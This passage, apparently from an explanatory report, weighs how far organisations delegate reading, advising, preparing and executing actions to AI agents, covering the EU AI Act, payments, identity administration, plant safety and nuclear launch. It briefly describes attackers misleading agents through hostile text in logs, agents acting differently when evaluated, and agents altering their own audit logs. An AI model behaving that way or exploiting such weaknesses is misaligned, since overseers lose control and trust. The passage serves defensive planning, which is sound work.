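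Other systems already in use when the duties begin fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. An energy company that installs a high-risk system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the requirements. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready, so companies shouldn't plan on another extension.

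The high-risk category is narrower than it first appears. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's commentary on the Commission's draft guidelines, calls it a "narrow gateway", because a system must meet several conditions at once. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples on each side of the line:

| What the AI system does | High-risk? | Why |
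|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Analyses traffic without triggering changes that affect safety | No | It only provides information |
| Translates between a transport control centre and drivers | Yes | Safe operation relies on their understanding each other |
| Warns a grid control centre of a likely outage | No | An operator decides, and other safeguards remain |
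| Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It informs critical decisions |
| Predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance | No | Separate safety systems keep working |

A system that only advises can still be high-risk if safety depends on its advice. Some cases are hard to classify. The Commission does not consider a tool that forecasts grid imbalances high-risk because the link to harm is indirect, though it accepts that a faulty forecast could disturb the electricity supply. But under the amended Act, a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A company with a similar tool would need legal advice, especially since the Commission's page refers to draft guidelines.

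This part of the Act doesn't cover most of the systems that companies connect to agents. For example, it doesn't cover the invoice assistant or an agent that manages employees' accounts at an ordinary company. The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its purpose, so a system outside that category isn't necessarily safe for an agent to run.

### Reading, advising, preparing and executing

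An organisation can delegate part of a task and keep the rest. The table divides delegation into four levels, each of which adds a new danger.

| Level | Invoice assistant | Agent at a waterworks | Danger it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reads supplier records | Reads exported pressure data | A leak |
| Advising | Says that an invoice is a duplicate | Suggests inspecting a pump | Someone acts on false advice |
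| Preparing | Adds a payment to the queue | Drafts new settings for the pump | Someone approves an error |
| Executing | Releases the payment | Changes the settings | Nobody has a chance to stop the error |

A company that bans agents from executing actions can still allow the other levels. For example, a waterworks could keep agents away from its controls but let one summarise maintenance reports.

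Read-only access is usually the safest kind, but some information is dangerous to expose. CISA and its partners advise giving priority to protecting network diagrams, equipment inventories and safety-related documents, because these stay useful to attackers for a long time. An agent that can read such documents could help someone plan an attack on a plant even if it has no control over the plant itself. A company might reasonably let an agent see today's pressure readings but not the plans of the control system.

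An agent that only gives advice is in effect making the decisions if engineers accept every suggestion without checking it. The agencies recommend training staff to compare an AI system's output with other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses. An engineer who hears a pump grinding can stop it without the agent's approval.

Having an agent prepare an action for approval lets people correct it, but only if they have independent information and enough time to check it. Some work doesn't allow that time. The agencies warn that when AI directly influences the control of equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

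### Five criteria for deciding

Five questions help decide how far to delegate a particular action:

- Reversibility: can the organisation undo the action, including its effects elsewhere?
- Extent of harm: what is the worst that one failure, or a series of similar failures, could cause?
- Exposure to untrusted content: who can write or alter what the agent reads?
- Time to detect: how long would it take someone to notice?
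- Independent check: does anything outside the agent's control show whether the action is right?

Adding up scores for these criteria would be misleading, because a plant that can explode doesn't become safe to delegate just because few strangers can write to its agent. Some of the criteria also depend on one another. In particular, an undo function helps only if someone notices the problem in time:

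```
time to notice + time to undo < time until the harm is permanent
```

Suppose the company with the invoice assistant holds each payment for 24 hours, reviews payments once a day and needs an hour to cancel one. A bad payment could wait almost 24 hours for review, so the cancellation might come too late. Holding payments for 48 hours would leave enough time. A moderately accurate agent with a reliable undo period can be safer than a more accurate one whose mistakes take effect immediately.

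The table applies the criteria to seven kinds of action. Administering identities means creating accounts, resetting passwords and deciding what each person or program can access.

| Action | Reversible? | Worst plausible harm | Who can influence what the agent reads | Time to detect | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising mail | Usually | A missed deadline or a costly false belief | Anyone who can email the company | Hours to weeks | The original message |
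| Changing code | Before release, yes; afterwards, not always | Loss of a service and its data | Authors of public issues, web pages and packages | Minutes to months | Tests and a human reviewer |
| Releasing payments | Often not | Loss of everything up to the payment limit | Suppliers and fraudsters | Until someone checks the accounts or a supplier complains | Verified supplier record or telephone call |
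| Administering identities | The access is, but not what someone did with it | Control of every connected system | Anyone who can send a support request | Possibly months | Staff records and the employee's manager |
| Deleting backups or audit logs | Only if another copy exists | No way to recover or investigate | Attackers, whose activity appears in the logs | Often not until someone needs them | A copy under separate control |
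| Operating plant safety controls | Injuries aren't | Deaths | Staff, equipment suppliers and anyone who can alter sensor data | Sometimes seconds | Separate sensors and shutdown equipment |
| Launching nuclear weapons | No | Millions of deaths | An adversary who can fake or hide an attack | Minutes | Other warning systems, if there is time |

These answers suggest different limits:

| Action | What an agent could reasonably do now | What to withhold |
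|---|---|---|
| Summarising mail | Summarise, with a link to each original | Deleting messages or sending mail without a check |
| Changing code | Write and test changes in an isolated copy | Releasing unreviewed changes to a live system |
| Releasing payments | Prepare payments, and perhaps release small ones to verified accounts after a delay | Large payments and payments to new accounts |
| Administering identities | Draft changes, and perhaps suspend suspicious accounts for a short time | Granting access or resetting administrators' passwords |
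| Deleting backups or audit logs | Read copies and report gaps | Any power to alter or delete the originals |
| Operating plant safety controls | Analyse exported data and suggest inspections | Safety decisions and changes to safety equipment |
| Launching nuclear weapons | Analysis with no connection to launch systems | The decision to launch and the steps that carry it out |

Letting an agent summarise a mailbox that contains bank details, or release small payments, is more permissive than the Five Eyes advice. The mailbox is sensitive even if the agent only summarises it, and releasing payments is hard to call low-risk at any size. Small payments are defensible only if the payment system itself caps the daily total at an amount the company can afford to lose and restricts payments to a list of accounts that the agent can't edit. A company without those limits should have a person release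 payments.

Identity administration deserves caution, even though most password resets are harmless. If an impostor gets an agent to reset an administrator's password, the impostor can use every system the administrator can. The company may take months to notice, because the impostor will be using a valid account.

### The case for delegating more

People also make mistakes, so a fair comparison with agents has to count human failures. The best evidence for this objection is Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, in which an automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Anthropic has since made that check the default, which makes the company one of the clearest proponents of giving agents more freedom in ordinary coding work.

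But even Anthropic wants careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. The testers were also approving a stream of routine requests, which people do badly. An engineer who tests a safety valve once a month may do much better. The useful comparison for a particular task is between the agent and the best practical alternative, which may be a person with a checklist, ordinary software, or an agent whose work a person checks.

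Whether errors happen in many places at once matters as well as how often they happen. Replacing the operators of 100 waterworks with copies of the same model could reduce ordinary accidents but increase the chance of an accident at many waterworks at once, because one trick can work on every copy.

Refusing to delegate also has drawbacks. In the generator example by CISA and its partners, the company hopes to reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. For a hospital's power supply, less downtime could save lives. However, the AI system in this example only needs to give advice, so the company could get those benefits without letting it control anything. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* treats giving up language models altogether as no longer realistic. This may be true of the economy as a whole, but an organisation can use models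 widely and still keep them out of its shutdown system.

Network defence is a stronger reason to give an AI agent deep access. Attackers already use AI agents to find exposed systems and steal keys, as in the campaign that Amazon reported. Suppose an intruder with a stolen account copies 500 customer records a minute. The intruder would get 60,000 records if an engineer took two hours to respond, but only 500 if a defensive agent suspended the account after one minute.

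Official documents allow for such defences. CISA and its partners list autonomous defence as a function of a business network that protects both office and industrial systems. The European Union's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* states that components used solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components, so AI systems used only for defence aren't classified as high-risk on that basis.

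A defensive agent doesn't need every administrative power, however. Suspending an account is usually easy to reverse, while granting access can give an intruder time to do permanent damage. A company could therefore let the agent take access away but not give it out. Even this creates a danger, because the agent reads logs that contain text from attackers. An attacker might mislead it into suspending the very staff who could stop the attack. To limit this, the company could:

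- cap the number of accounts the agent can suspend in an hour
- make each suspension expire unless a person renews it
- keep a few emergency accounts that the agent can't touch

Defensive agents need tighter limits on industrial networks than on office networks. Disconnecting an office computer is an inconvenience, but disconnecting a control-room display could leave operators unable to see what the plant is doing. On an industrial network, the agent could raise an alarm and leave the disconnection to an operator.

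Supporters of wider delegation can also point out that today's limits may soon be out of date. Xiang and colleagues, for example, are willing to let general-purpose agents work without a complete formal guarantee. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a more gradual approach of giving the agent little access and autonomy at first, evaluating it continually, and expanding or reducing its role according to the results.

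Starting an agent on small payments is a sensible way to find common errors, since a company can learn a lot about them from a thousand routine invoices. It can learn much less about rare attacks, because those invoices may not include any. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. A clean record on small payments is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle large ones, which attract more determined fraudsters.

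### "Not yet" and "never"

Some reasons for not delegating a task to an AI agent would disappear if the technology or the surrounding system improved, but others would remain even if the agent never made a mistake.

| Reason for withholding the task | Limit it supports | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text can misdirect the model | Not yet | Designs that withstand skilled outside attackers in real work |
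| Standards and tests are immature | Not yet | Tests that predict failures in use |
| A mistake takes effect immediately | Not yet | An undo period that the agent can't shorten |
| Disasters are too rare to measure | Not yet, perhaps for decades | Independent safeguards that reduce the evidence needed |
| The agent would control the record of its own actions | Never | Nothing about the agent's quality |
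| A person must be answerable for the decision | Never | A change in what society considers legitimate |

The Five Eyes advice amounts to "not yet", because the agencies attribute their caution to immature security practices and standards. David C's position is harder to classify, because a company can make the remaining risk tolerable by limiting what a misled agent can do, even if models don't improve. For example, Railway made deletions reversible for 48 hours, so the same mistake by the same model would do much less harm.

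The history of SQL injection gives some reason to hope that systems that should not be delegated yet could be delegated later. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of breaches led to safer defaults that have made the flaw rare in websites. But developers already had a complete fix in parameterised queries. Companies that delegate sensitive work today because they expect a similar fix for language models are relying on one that may not arrive.

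An AI agent should never be able to alter the only audit log of its own actions. Companies likewise don't let accountants be the only auditors of their own books, however honest they are, because the audit exists to test that honesty. A different agent with separate credentials could search the logs for problems. Ordinary software can delete old logs on a fixed schedule, since this needs no judgement.

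Plant safety involves both kinds of limit. The agencies object to language models making safety decisions because the models are unreliable. That could change, though the current advice leaves room for exceptions only in the word "almost". The agent that runs a plant must always be kept away from the equipment that catches its errors, because that equipment is useful only while it remains independent.

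The decision to launch nuclear weapons is the strongest case for never delegating to an AI agent. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles and because ground radar showed nothing. The software had failed, and Petrov kept the error from going further by considering other evidence.

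One incident can't show that people always judge better, and a different officer might have passed the warning on. But there are reasons not to delegate launch decisions even if people are no more accurate than AI. Nobody can test a launch system against a representative sample of nuclear crises or correct a mistaken launch afterwards. Even a perfect record in simulations wouldn't settle who has the right to decide. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still analyse satellite images, but analysts would need to confirm any warning with evidence from outside that system.
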